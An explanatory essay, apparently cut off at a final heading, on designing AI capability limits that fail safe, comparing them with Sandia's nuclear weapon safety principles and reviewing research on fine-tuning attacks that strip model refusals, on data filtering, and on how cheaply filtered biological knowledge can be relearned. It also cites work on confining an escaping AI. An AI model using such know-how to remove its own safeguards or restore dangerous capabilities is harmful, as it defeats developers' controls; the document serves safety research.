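# Designing AI capability limits that fail safe under abnormal conditions

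## What is a fail-safe capability limit?

A capability limit is a measure meant to stop an AI system from performing a class of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen. It is fail safe if the dangerous ability becomes unavailable when something breaks or when conditions fall outside the range the designers expected. Engineers developed the idea long before AI, and its most demanding use is in American nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for many of their safety features, aims to ensure that fire, impact or stray electricity makes a weapon unable to detonate, even in an accident nobody foresaw. Few AI capability limits work like that. Usually the model has the ability, and its developer relies on further training or on software around the model to keep the model from using it.

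Suppose a hospital uses a language model (a program trained on a very large set of examples to produce text and code) that is good at finding flaws in software. The security staff use it to check the code in their infusion pumps, hoping to fix any flaws before a criminal finds them. The same skill would be just as useful to an attacker. The developer tested the model mostly on modern, public code, but the pumps run much older and more unusual code. Some months later, a contractor retrains the model on a few thousand old appointment letters so that it can draft new ones. Later still, a failing disk corrupts a log file, and the model treats the corrupted text as part of a request.

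The right outcome for the flaw-finding ability differs in each case. The staff want it for the pumps, so it should stay available to them if the check on who is asking still works on material this unfamiliar, and lapse if it doesn't. A letter-writing tool has no use for flaw-finding, so after the retraining the ability should be gone or still behind whatever lock it had. When the garbled file arrives, the ability should switch off until a person has looked at what happened. At a minimum, none of these events should leave the limit looser than before. Even that may be hard to meet. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that harmless and commonly used datasets have weakened models' safeguards in retraining, so the appointment letters alone might loosen the limit.

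### Weights, and who holds them

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. According to the NTIA, a telecommunications and information agency in the US Commerce Department, the developer trains the model on many examples, and the weights come to encode what it has learned. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset, as the contractor did with the letters.

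The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. If the hospital's model is closed, the contractor had to fine-tune it through the developer's service, where the developer could screen the letters and test the result. If a fault turns up later, the developer can repair it for every customer at once. An open-weight developer can do none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public, and that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix. Anyone who runs the model can also delete the filters around it, so a limit that isn't optional has to be built into the weights themselves.

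The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks, so a dangerous ability that exists only on a company's servers today will probably be downloadable before long.

### Lacking a capability and refusing to use it

A model may fail to write an attack program because it never learned how, or because later training taught it to refuse such requests even though it is able to fulfill them. The two cases can look identical to a user asking it questions.

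Damage affects a model that refuses a task differently from one that lacks the ability to do it. A refusal is learned behaviour on top of an ability that is still there, so fine-tuning can disturb the refusal and leave the ability intact. A missing ability has no such mechanism to break. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive changes to a model, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found at least one highly effective attack on the refusals of each of the 21 open-weight models they tested. They distinguish these refusal-based safeguards from "ignorance-based" ones, where the model lacks the knowledge in the first place.

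Still, lacking a capability is a matter of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of a model's original training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing capabilities through fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to add protection after the main training. With enough fine-tuning, however, the knowledge comes back. Filtering looks harder to apply to software flaws than to biology, since finding a flaw takes much the same skill as writing good code, and it isn't obvious what to filter out.

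### Four ways to fail

Engineers have separate words for what a device does when part of it breaks, and people who write about AI often run them together.

A *fail-safe* device ends up in a harmless state when it fails. The air brake on a train is the classic example. Pressure in a pipe along the whole train keeps the brakes released. If the train breaks in two, the pipe loses its air, and the drop in pressure puts the brakes on in both halves without a person or computer having to detect the break.

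*Fail closed* and *fail open* are narrower terms about access. When a safeguard breaks or gets no valid answer, a fail-closed design denies access and a fail-open design allows it. In a power cut, the electric lock on a hospital's drug store should fail closed, so that nobody can steal opioids. The magnet that holds a fire exit shut should fail open, so that people aren't trapped in smoke. Both designs are fail safe because the harm to avoid is different at each door.

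A *fail-operational* system has to keep working through a fault. A fly-by-wire airliner, for example, has no safe state to switch to at cruising altitude, so it carries several flight computers. If one fails, the others can keep controlling the aircraft.

For the flaw-finding ability, closed is almost always the safe direction, since a hospital loses little if it goes without its code checker for an afternoon. The exception is a hospital under attack, whose defenders may need the tool most when the inputs look strangest. Nuclear weapons must also meet two competing demands. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the President has authorised it, and never otherwise. The two demands don't conflict in an accident, because nobody needs a bomb in a burning aircraft to work, so a designer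 can let the fire ruin it.

A general-purpose AI model has no such simple solution. The hospital's model may also be summarising patient notes overnight, so making the whole model unusable to remove one ability would cause harm. The hospital needs the dangerous ability to fail closed while the rest of the model is fail operational, which is possible only if the two are separable.

### Abnormal conditions

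Weapon designers use the word "abnormal" for accident environments such as a fire or a crash. For an AI system, the term covers distribution shift, anomalous input and tampering, all of which the hospital encountered.

*Distribution shift* is a change that makes the inputs in use differ from those the system was trained and tested on. *WaXup* (2026) singles out the important case of covariate shift, where the change is in the inputs. The developer tested the model on inputs x that occurred with probability p(x), but the hospital's inputs occur with a different probability q(x). The old pump code is an example, because the overall mix of files has changed even if no single file looks odd. Distribution shift affects refusals as much as abilities, because the model learned both from examples. A request phrased in terms of forty-year-old machine code may not resemble any of the requests the model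 learned to refuse.

An *anomalous input* is a particular input well outside what the system normally receives, such as the garbled log file. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is the same as before once the input is gone.

*Tampering* means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), by accident or on purpose, so that its safeguards weaken. A change to the weights lasts until someone reverses it, and it can also cause a distribution shift for other safety software. *WaXup* concerns a component that must work on many fine-tuned versions of one base model, so the weights are effectively an input to that component. A version fine-tuned at a different learning rate or on different data can fall outside the range of versions the component was trained on. A monitor built for the hospital's original model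 might therefore misread the contractor's version, even if the contractor never changed the monitor.

Hossain and colleagues count a model as successfully tampered with only if its safeguards weaken while its general abilities largely survive, which in practice means its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by at most 10%. They need this cap because heavier attacks can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much help to anyone. For fail-safe design, that is a good outcome. A limit can be tamper-proof in this sense without surviving every change to the weights, as long as any change that removes the limit also removes the dangerous ability.

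### Accident and attack

The conditions in the hospital case arose by accident, but a thief could have caused them deliberately by fine-tuning the model on attack programs or writing a file to confuse it. A design that handles such accidents may still fail against a deliberate attack.

A deliberate attacker is more likely to remove a limit than an accident is, because the attacker can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that one fine-tuning run in a thousand happens to knock out the limit and leave the ability intact. The contractor, who runs it once, takes a risk of 0.1%. Someone who makes 40 independent attempts succeeds about 4% of the time, and someone who makes 1,000 succeeds about 63% of the time. These figures understate the risk, because a real attacker learns from each failure. Hossain and colleagues account for this kind of search in their tests by giving each attack on each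 model 40 trials with different settings and reporting the most harmful result within the cap on lost ability.

A password also leaves a gap, because it keeps strangers away from the model but doesn't stop the contractor, who was authorized to use it.

Sandia divides its own work this way in *Safety and Security*, a short public statement. Safety means preventing energy from reaching the nuclear explosive unintentionally, and Sandia's engineers rely on basic scientific principles to do this. Security means denying adversaries access to the weapon and its internal features so that they cannot set it off. For security too, Sandia tries not to depend on predicting the threat, but its designs work alongside the physical security that the military and the National Nuclear Security Administration provide. An open-weight model on a stranger's computer has no such protection, so the comparison between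 weapons and AI holds better for accidents than for attacks.

### What AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear engineering

Most of what AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear engineering comes from power plants. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) modelled the confinement of a dangerous AI on a reactor's layers of protection. The innermost layer is a fail-safe design for the AI itself. The second limits the AI's capabilities and includes circuit breakers that trip if it starts to improve itself. The third isolates it from the outside world, and the last is a remote means of stopping an AI that has escaped. Turchin based the circuit breakers on a reactor's emergency shutdown, in which cadmium rods drop into the core when detectors pick up a rise in neutrons.

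Turchin expects confinement to fail eventually, so he proposes limiting how many times the AI is used. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, a thousand uses leave about a 90% chance of no disaster. This calculation requires an error rate that is known and stays constant from one use to the next, which one would least expect under abnormal conditions.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, start from this difficulty. Conventional risk analysis lists every bad event i, estimates its yearly frequency f and its cost c, and adds up the products:

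R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

Nobody can write out that list for a new kind of AI system, especially when an adversary is adding to it. From a catalogue of more than a hundred strategies, they recommend some that don't need the list, including fail-safe design. Their example is software that goes into a safe state, such as handing over to a human, if an anomaly occurs. Unlike the train's brakes, this helps only if something detects the anomaly.

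Other writers discuss defence in depth, which means stacking different protective layers so that one can catch what another misses. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the general principle but warns that the details transfer badly. Duplicate hardware is less useful in a software system, because two copies of one filter will miss the same input, and an AI safeguard's chance of failure is harder to estimate than a pump's. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a more radical lesson from Chernobyl, that adding safety devices to an inherently unsafe reactor is not enough. It proposes entangling a model's values with its intelligence from the start of training. If that worked, it would come close to the property that the hospital needs, since nobody could remove the values without damaging the intelligence.

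Weapons come up less often, and mostly in discussions of how to guard or govern them rather than how to engineer them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) mentions the isolation of warheads and the rule that several people must verify access, which are ways of guarding a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, and sorts them into early governance, international strategy, international institutions and domestic regulation. None of these categories covers the engineering inside a warhead, though a search for governance research could have missed a purely technical paper. The closest the review comes to discussing a weapon component is one mention of "Permissive Action Links for AI", in connection with a study of when rival states share nuclear safety technology.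 A permissive action link is a coded lock against unauthorised use, so it concerns security more than accidents.

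## How do Sandia's principles keep a weapon inoperable in an accident?

To guard against accidents, crews kept the nuclear material out of early American atomic bombs until the aircraft was on its way to the target. Before then, the material sat in a capsule in its own container, called a birdcage. Bombs without capsules still held high explosive, and *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) mentions several accidents in which the explosive went off, though none of these could have become a nuclear explosion.

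The practice ended in the late 1950s. Inserting a capsule took time that a crew might not have after a surprise attack, and nobody could insert one into a missile's warhead in flight. Handling the capsules also exposed workers to more radiation. In the sealed-pit weapons that followed, the factory permanently builds the nuclear material into the middle of the high explosive. In the terms used earlier for AI models, weapons went from lacking a capability to having a locked one.

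The first safety devices protected poorly against accidents. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes safety switches driven by a small electric motor that ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply. When the crew flipped a control, current drove the motor, which turned the switch from safe to armed. A loose live wire touching the motor's terminals would turn it too. Designers also added devices that sensed acceleration or air pressure and allowed arming only under the conditions of a real delivery. But a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft meets much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

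### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that collects declassified government records, has published Sandia's reports on what happened to the bombs.

One bomb's parachute opened, and for that bomb the accident closely resembled a real attack. The aircraft's break-up pulled out the pins that usually come out on release. The bomb's internal battery started, and the arming sequence ran normally until it reached the arm/safe switch, which was set to safe. The bomb landed almost undamaged. The other bomb fell without a parachute, got less far through the sequence and broke apart on the ground. According to the librarians' website Free Government Information, which quotes a Sandia report declassified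 in 2014, the impact turned one bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts.

In 1969, Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, reviewed the accident. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* quotes his memo's conclusion that one "low voltage switch stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". The bomb with the parachute had four safety mechanisms, and the accident had damaged or activated three of them. Jones had little confidence in the fourth, the switch, because shorted wires or human error had sometimes left such switches armed during flights.

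Stevens (2001), a former head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that in 1962 four bombs came off an alert aircraft with their switches in the armed position. After months of work, an investigator found that a loose nut in one of the aircraft's junction boxes had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the crew's control.

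### What fire does to a circuit board

Engineers had assumed that an accident would tend to disable a weapon's electronics. They expected melting solder to break the circuit in a fire, and a short circuit to ground to leave the bomb a dud. They relied on this damage to keep the weapon safe and built elaborate probability tables on these assumptions. Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw because some of the assumptions had no technical basis.

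Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia tested how electrical materials and components behave under accident conditions, starting with bare materials, such as the plastic that coats copper wire, and moving on to whole circuit boards sealed in plastic. Stevens reports that every sealing plastic they tested, normally an insulator, charred within a certain range of temperatures and heating times, and that the char conducted electricity. In one test, engineers ran a very high current through the ground circuit of a board from the W72, a warhead that had just entered production. Charring and splattered metal created new electrical paths between circuits that the designers had kept apart. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the five or so finished units, and then added fuses to the design.

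Other hardware was no safer. Weaver describes wires from opposite sides of a warhead touching, and switches that an impact or a stray signal could force closed. Engineers can design around a consistent fault much more easily than around a board that fails differently from one fire to the next.

Accidents also combine hazards in ways that designers did not plan for. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire with five nuclear weapons on board, so the weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, concludes from this that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in a single accident, either all at once or in the worst possible sequence.

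### The Walske criteria

By the time of these tests, the Pentagon had decided how unlikely an accidental nuclear explosion had to be. Weaver recounts that one of its earlier studies assumed the public would accept such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs.

Later requirements typically gave a figure of one in a million without saying what the unit was. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, saw the difficulty. If the figure applied to each weapon, Stevens explains, then a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons carried a risk of one in a hundred, which nobody in authority could accept. Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set both the numbers and the units. Before the weapon receives the signal that begins arming, the probability of a premature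 nuclear detonation caused by component malfunctions must not exceed:

- 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime, in normal environments;
- 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per exposure or accident, in abnormal environments.

A weapon has to remain fully reliable in normal environments, which are the expected conditions of storage, transport and use, but in abnormal environments it only has to stay safe. For 10,000 weapons in normal environments, the new limit gives a total risk of 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, over the weapons' lifetimes. A "nuclear detonation" means a nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT.

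Both limits apply only if the weapon receives no input except specified signals, such as those for monitoring and control. Sandia's engineers treat stray electricity from a wreck as part of the accident, so a design has to withstand it. But the limits don't cover a skilled attacker who takes the weapon apart, or someone who sends the correct arming signal without permission. Neither is a random event with a known frequency. Stevens once set up a group to find an acceptable level of risk for a weapon that would destroy itself, without a nuclear explosion, after a severe accident or an attempt to bypass its controls. The group gave up because deliberate acts were too hard to deal with. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore a standard for accidents, and quoting it as a measure of security would be a mistake.

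Walske predicted in his letter that the new standards would not add to the time or cost of developing a weapon. This proved optimistic because the existing designs could not support that claim.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's design approach is called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It starts from the fact that a nuclear weapon cannot detonate unless the right kind of energy reaches a few critical parts, such as the detonators and the circuit that fires them.

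*Isolation* means separating those parts from any energy that could set them off. Designers enclose them in a metal barrier that forms a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that carries electric current around its contents. The space inside is the exclusion region. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also useless, because it would block the firing energy too. The barrier therefore needs a gate to let that energy in.

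The gate is a *strong link*, a rugged mechanical switch that stays in its safe position when damaged. In one design, a gap separates the two halves of a transformer, and almost no energy can cross until the mechanism moves small pieces of magnetic material into the gap. In another, the switch holds a small explosive pellet out of line, so a detonator that fires by accident has no path to the main explosive.

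*Incompatibility* means that the signal that opens the gate must be one that no accident would produce. Designers therefore avoid some common signals, such as Wolfgang's example of 440-volt three-phase power, which is a standard commercial supply. A strong link responds only to a *unique signal*, typically a series of 24 events, each of which is one of two kinds. Two motors or solenoids turn the events into movements, and a mechanical discriminator advances one step for each correct movement. The gate opens only after the last step.

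A sequence of 24 events, each either A or B, has 2²⁴ possible patterns, or about 16.8 million. That number alone is weak evidence of safety, because damaged wiring doesn't produce events at random. A short circuit is more likely to give a steady current or a regular flicker, so engineers choose patterns that resemble neither. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) reproduces a sample with twelve events of each kind in an irregular order, beginning A, B, B. A wire that flickered evenly between A and B would fail to match it at the third event.

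Most strong links lock in a safe state after one wrong event, and further signals can neither move the mechanism forward nor return it to the start. This matters because an accident can last a long time. If the switch started again after every mistake and random events arrived at, for example, a thousand per second, it would open after about nine hours on average. With only one try, its chance of opening is one in 16.8 million, however long the accident lasts.

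The weapon must also not contain the signal that shows human intent, because a damaged circuit might send a stored signal to the strong link by accident. The crew supplies the signal from outside when they have orders to use the weapon. Brewer suggests checking which parts of the weapon would need to change if the signal changed. Any such part other than the strong link may already hold some of the signal's information.

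Modern weapons have two strong links with different patterns. One opens to the signal of human intent, and the other to a signal that indicates the right flight path. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, the weapon often stores the flight-path signal in a subsystem that releases it after sensing the expected motion. An accident can produce this signal more easily than the human-intent signal, as Goldsboro showed, because a fall can resemble a flight but can't supply the crew's pattern.

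The *inoperability* principle is needed because no barrier lasts forever. A jet-fuel fire can eventually weaken or melt even exotic alloys. Designers therefore choose a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, called the *weak link*, and make sure it fails permanently before the barrier does. Wolfgang compares the two to an ice-cream bar and a steel padlock in a fire, where the ice cream melts long before the padlock softens. A common weak link is the capacitor that stores the electrical energy for the detonators, built from materials with a low melting point.

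Donnell combines the principles in a definition of "assured safety": the weapon keeps dangerous energy away from its critical parts until after it has become irreversibly unable to work. If *t*(weak) is the time at which the weak link fails and *t*(barrier) is the time at which the barrier or a strong link first gives way, then the design has to ensure that

*t*(weak) < *t*(barrier)

in every credible fire. Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race.

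### One fire, step by step

Wolfgang works through a transport accident in which a power line comes down on the weapon and the vehicle's fuel catches fire. With the details of the hardware filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. The crash damages an ordinary on/off safety switch that protects the weapon during normal handling. The designers assume that it no longer helps.
2. The power line touches the casing. The barrier carries the current around the exclusion region, and the strong links stay safe because mains current is not a unique signal.
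3. Wiring outside the barrier chars and starts to send stray pulses to a strong link. The pattern is wrong, and the strong link locks.
4. Heat soaks through the barrier, and the capacitor melts. The weapon can no longer detonate, and cooling it down will not repair it.
5. The barrier and strong links begin to fail. Current may now reach the firing circuit, but the circuit has lost the part that would store the energy to fire the detonators.

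In a fire, the barrier and strong links stay sound at least until the capacitor melts, and the melted capacitor leaves the weapon inoperable. Its safety therefore never depends on how quickly firefighters arrive or on a sensor that has to recognise a fire.

Without the fire, the capacitor would survive, and the two strong links alone would have to keep the weapon inoperable. The capacitor is a weak link designed to fail when heated, and a purely electrical accident produces too little heat to destroy it. Designers therefore need both kinds of part, and Sandia encourages additional weak links that fail under crushing or impact.

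The protection is also limited to preventing a nuclear explosion. The high explosive can still burn or go off and scatter plutonium, as it did in B-52 crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968.

A weak link with a lower melting point than the strong link won't always fail first, because a fire doesn't heat a weapon evenly. Plummer and Greenwood report that in the first generation of strong links, the capacitor was not always close to the switch it was meant to fail before. A local hot spot could damage the strong link while the capacitor still worked. Designers prefer to put the two side by side so that both get the same heat. In the design with the explosive pellet, the pellet is itself the weak link.

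### Multiplying the odds

The fourth principle, *independence*, is how Sandia gets from parts that people can build to a figure of one in a million. For two safety subsystems A and B, the probability that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the failure of A makes the failure of B no more likely, the last term is simply P(B). Two subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents then give

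10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶,

which meets Walske's limit for abnormal environments. A third subsystem of the same quality gives 10⁻⁹, the limit for normal environments. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, describes the usual arrangement as two subsystems for accidents and one more for normal conditions. In the fire above, the on/off switch was the extra one, so losing it in the crash did not break the rule.

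A single switch that failed only once in a million times would in theory do the same job, but a one-in-a-thousand switch is much easier to build and check. Wolfgang notes that to check a one-in-a-million switch, engineers would have to test far more switches than anyone would ever make for the weapons.

Multiplying the two subsystems' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, which they don't if one blow can break both. Sandia therefore builds the two strong links with different mechanisms and different signals. Ideally each would also have its own weak link, but Plummer and Greenwood say there is not always room. Brewer concedes that with so little accident data, calling two subsystems independent is partly a matter of judgement. He recommends arguing for independence from differences in how and when they operate, and from their physical separation. Whether anyone could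 support such odds for an AI system is a harder question, discussed later.

### Why Sandia did not rely on accident records

American weapons went through 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980 without a nuclear detonation. That is far too few to show a risk below one in a million, although military spokesmen in the 1960s described an accidental explosion as practically impossible. The accidents also differed from one another, and nobody could say that the next would resemble any of them.

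Weapon safety was hard to calculate. Stevens had watched contractors produce safety estimates with two-digit negative exponents and no supporting data. To see how hard a sound calculation would be, the department had a computer trace every way a fairly simple electrical system could fail dangerously. The real circuits were classified, so the engineers used a made-up electric stove with a comparable set of switches. Even the stove had far too many failure paths for anyone to examine.

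Because predicting everything a weapon might do in a fire was hopeless, Stevens's department turned to choosing one thing the weapon should do, designing it to do that, and checking that it did. A capacitor made of a material with a known melting point will fail above that temperature whether the heat comes from jet fuel, rocket propellant or a burning warehouse. Donnell calls such facts first principles of physics and chemistry, and gives melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength as examples.

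This approach needs only a few well-understood parts. It doesn't matter how the circuit boards outside the barrier behave in a fire, because the safety argument doesn't depend on them. The critical features are also passive, so they work without power, software or a person's decision. Tests still matter, but mainly to check that designers understand the parts correctly. Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests could cover all the possible accidents, so designers have to build the safety in.

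This argument justifies more confidence than a clean accident record does, because it covers accidents that nobody has thought of, as long as they involve heat, force or electricity acting on known materials. It can still be wrong. The hot-spot problem appeared in a design that followed all the principles, and Weaver points out that engineers in the 1950s also believed their weapons were safe. In records quoted by the National Security Archive, one official at a weapons laboratory wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The one-in-a-million figure is best read as a design target supported by a good argument, since nobody has measured it.

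### Always and never

Every device that helps a weapon meet the "never" demand makes it a little harder to meet the "always" demand, which is that the weapon work when the President orders its use. If a strong link sticks, for example, an authorised weapon becomes a dud. Sandia met resistance when it proposed sensing devices for missile warheads in the late 1950s. Its staff called the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The Army objected that another switch would reduce reliability.

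Some people inside Sandia objected too. In early 1974, some of its engineers proposed fitting strong and weak links to older bombs. Stevens recalls that two vice presidents opposed the idea, partly because a retrofit would suggest that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, and partly because new weapons would eventually replace the old ones. That November another vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government anyway, recommending that seven types of weapon be retired or refitted, and kept off alert aircraft in the meantime unless national security absolutely required otherwise. The government mostly delayed. Sandia's engineers gave visiting officials a briefing that included a room of burned circuit boards, and two of the most senior visitors got angry. About 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990.

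Operators could still make a weapon with the new parts less safe. Stevens describes a case in which the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when crews loaded the weapon, and to keep the weapon on alert in that state.

Adoption was slow for practical reasons as well. Refitting was expensive, and some older firing systems had no space for a strong link, so the principles mostly entered the stockpile when new weapons replaced old ones. In 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia's engineers first recommended the approach, only about half of the weapons used it, according to Weaver. Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern American weapons followed the principles. For most of the Cold War, cost and the reluctance of the people in charge held back adoption more than a lack of engineering knowledge did.

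### Four tests

An AI model has no melting point, so designers cannot copy the hardware directly. But the reasons the hardware works can be restated as four questions about any capability limit. The Goldsboro bomb does badly on all four, even though it did not explode.

One test of an AI limit, drawn from Sandia's principles of isolation and incompatibility, is whether the dangerous ability is off by default. A weapon with strong links stays safe unless it receives one particular signal that no accident would produce. The Goldsboro bomb was set to safe, but ordinary aircraft current could have changed the setting. An AI limit passes if the dangerous ability is unavailable until a specific authorisation arrives, but fails if the ability is available to everyone and a safeguard has to recognise each bad request to block it.

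*Does the safeguard fail only after the capability does?* This test comes from the inoperability principle and generalizes the thermal race. The Goldsboro bomb had no part that would reliably have broken before its last switch did. In the hospital example, retraining on appointment letters might damage both the flaw-finding ability and the safeguard around it. The limit passes if the ability is always lost first, with no stage at which it remains without the safeguard.

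At Goldsboro, the break-up of a single aircraft defeated three of four safety mechanisms, so their number overstated the protection. An AI system's safeguards are likewise not independent if one event, such as the hospital's garbled log file, could get past several of them for the same reason.

*Can designers predict its behaviour from understanding, not only from trials?* Sandia's engineers can explain why a capacitor would fail in a fire they have never tested. Their predecessors had only assumptions about solder and a run of accidents without a nuclear explosion. An AI limit passes this test if its developers can explain why it will hold under conditions they haven't tried and which assumptions that depends on, but fails if the only evidence is that nobody has broken it yet.

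## Can a dangerous capability be left out or built into a removable part?

An early atomic bomb without its capsule of nuclear material could not produce a nuclear explosion, whatever happened to the aircraft carrying it. AI developers can similarly apply Sandia's isolation principle to knowledge instead of energy, in two ways. They can take dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns the capability, which is like never making the capsule. Or they can train the model so that the capability collects in a known set of weights, and then delete those weights or keep them switched off, which is closer to carrying the capsule in a separate container.

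### Leaving the knowledge out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large, general collection of text. Data filtering means removing documents from that collection before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported the tenfold gain in resistance mentioned earlier in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on general text with or without documents related to biological weapons. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need.

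Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. If the program finds fewer than two of these words, the document goes straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents get through this way.
2. A small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain dangerous material. The program drops any document that scores above a set threshold.

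A word search takes almost no computation, and the classifier has to read fewer than a tenth of the documents, so the filtering used only about 0.83% of the computation that went into training. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers filtered more strictly by skipping the classifier and dropping every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only in the final phase, and only for one of the two kinds of filtered model.

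Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could get right from the answer choices alone, and added a format in which a model cannot compare the choices. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general knowledge tests stayed about the same.

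The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The tenfold gain over protection added after pretraining comes from this test.

In a test more relevant to the hospital, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no hostile intent. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a kind of later training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of those subjects. Filtered models have no separate safeguard for fine-tuning to damage, and appointment letters contain no virology, so retraining on them cannot supply the missing knowledge. However, a hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own virology laboratory's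 papers could restore some of that knowledge without meaning to.

O'Brien and colleagues tried, without success, to go beyond filtering by also teaching the model false information. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents to make them false, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false documents slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that any text resembling biology helped the models guess.

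### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues reported to estimate that one full fine-tuning run would cost about $50.

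That price assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text may be the real obstacle, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This would make it difficult to restore a model's knowledge of unpublished laboratory technique, but not of published virus sequences, which an attacker can download.

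Maiwald and colleagues tested the second situation. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data as a safety measure. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, on data without viral proteins. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79.

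The filter also worked unevenly. Most of the drop in performance came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one. A developer who looked only at the average would have overestimated how much the filter limited the model's capability on flu viruses.

Estimates of how much text an attacker needs to restore a filtered capability vary widely with the definition of recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered it out of the training data of models with up to about a billion weights. At the largest size, training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers brought a filtered model level with an unfiltered one. That is about 3,000 times fewer tokens than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*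 withstood. But Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict the words of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, which had trained on educational web pages. A model can probably get close to that standard by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead measured recovery by asking the model questions.

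Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make relearning require more data. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This ratio grew with model size, starting at three for the model with 113 million weights. Two million tokens is still only a few dozen books, so this method also makes relearning harder but doesn't prevent it.

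### Information that arrives in the input

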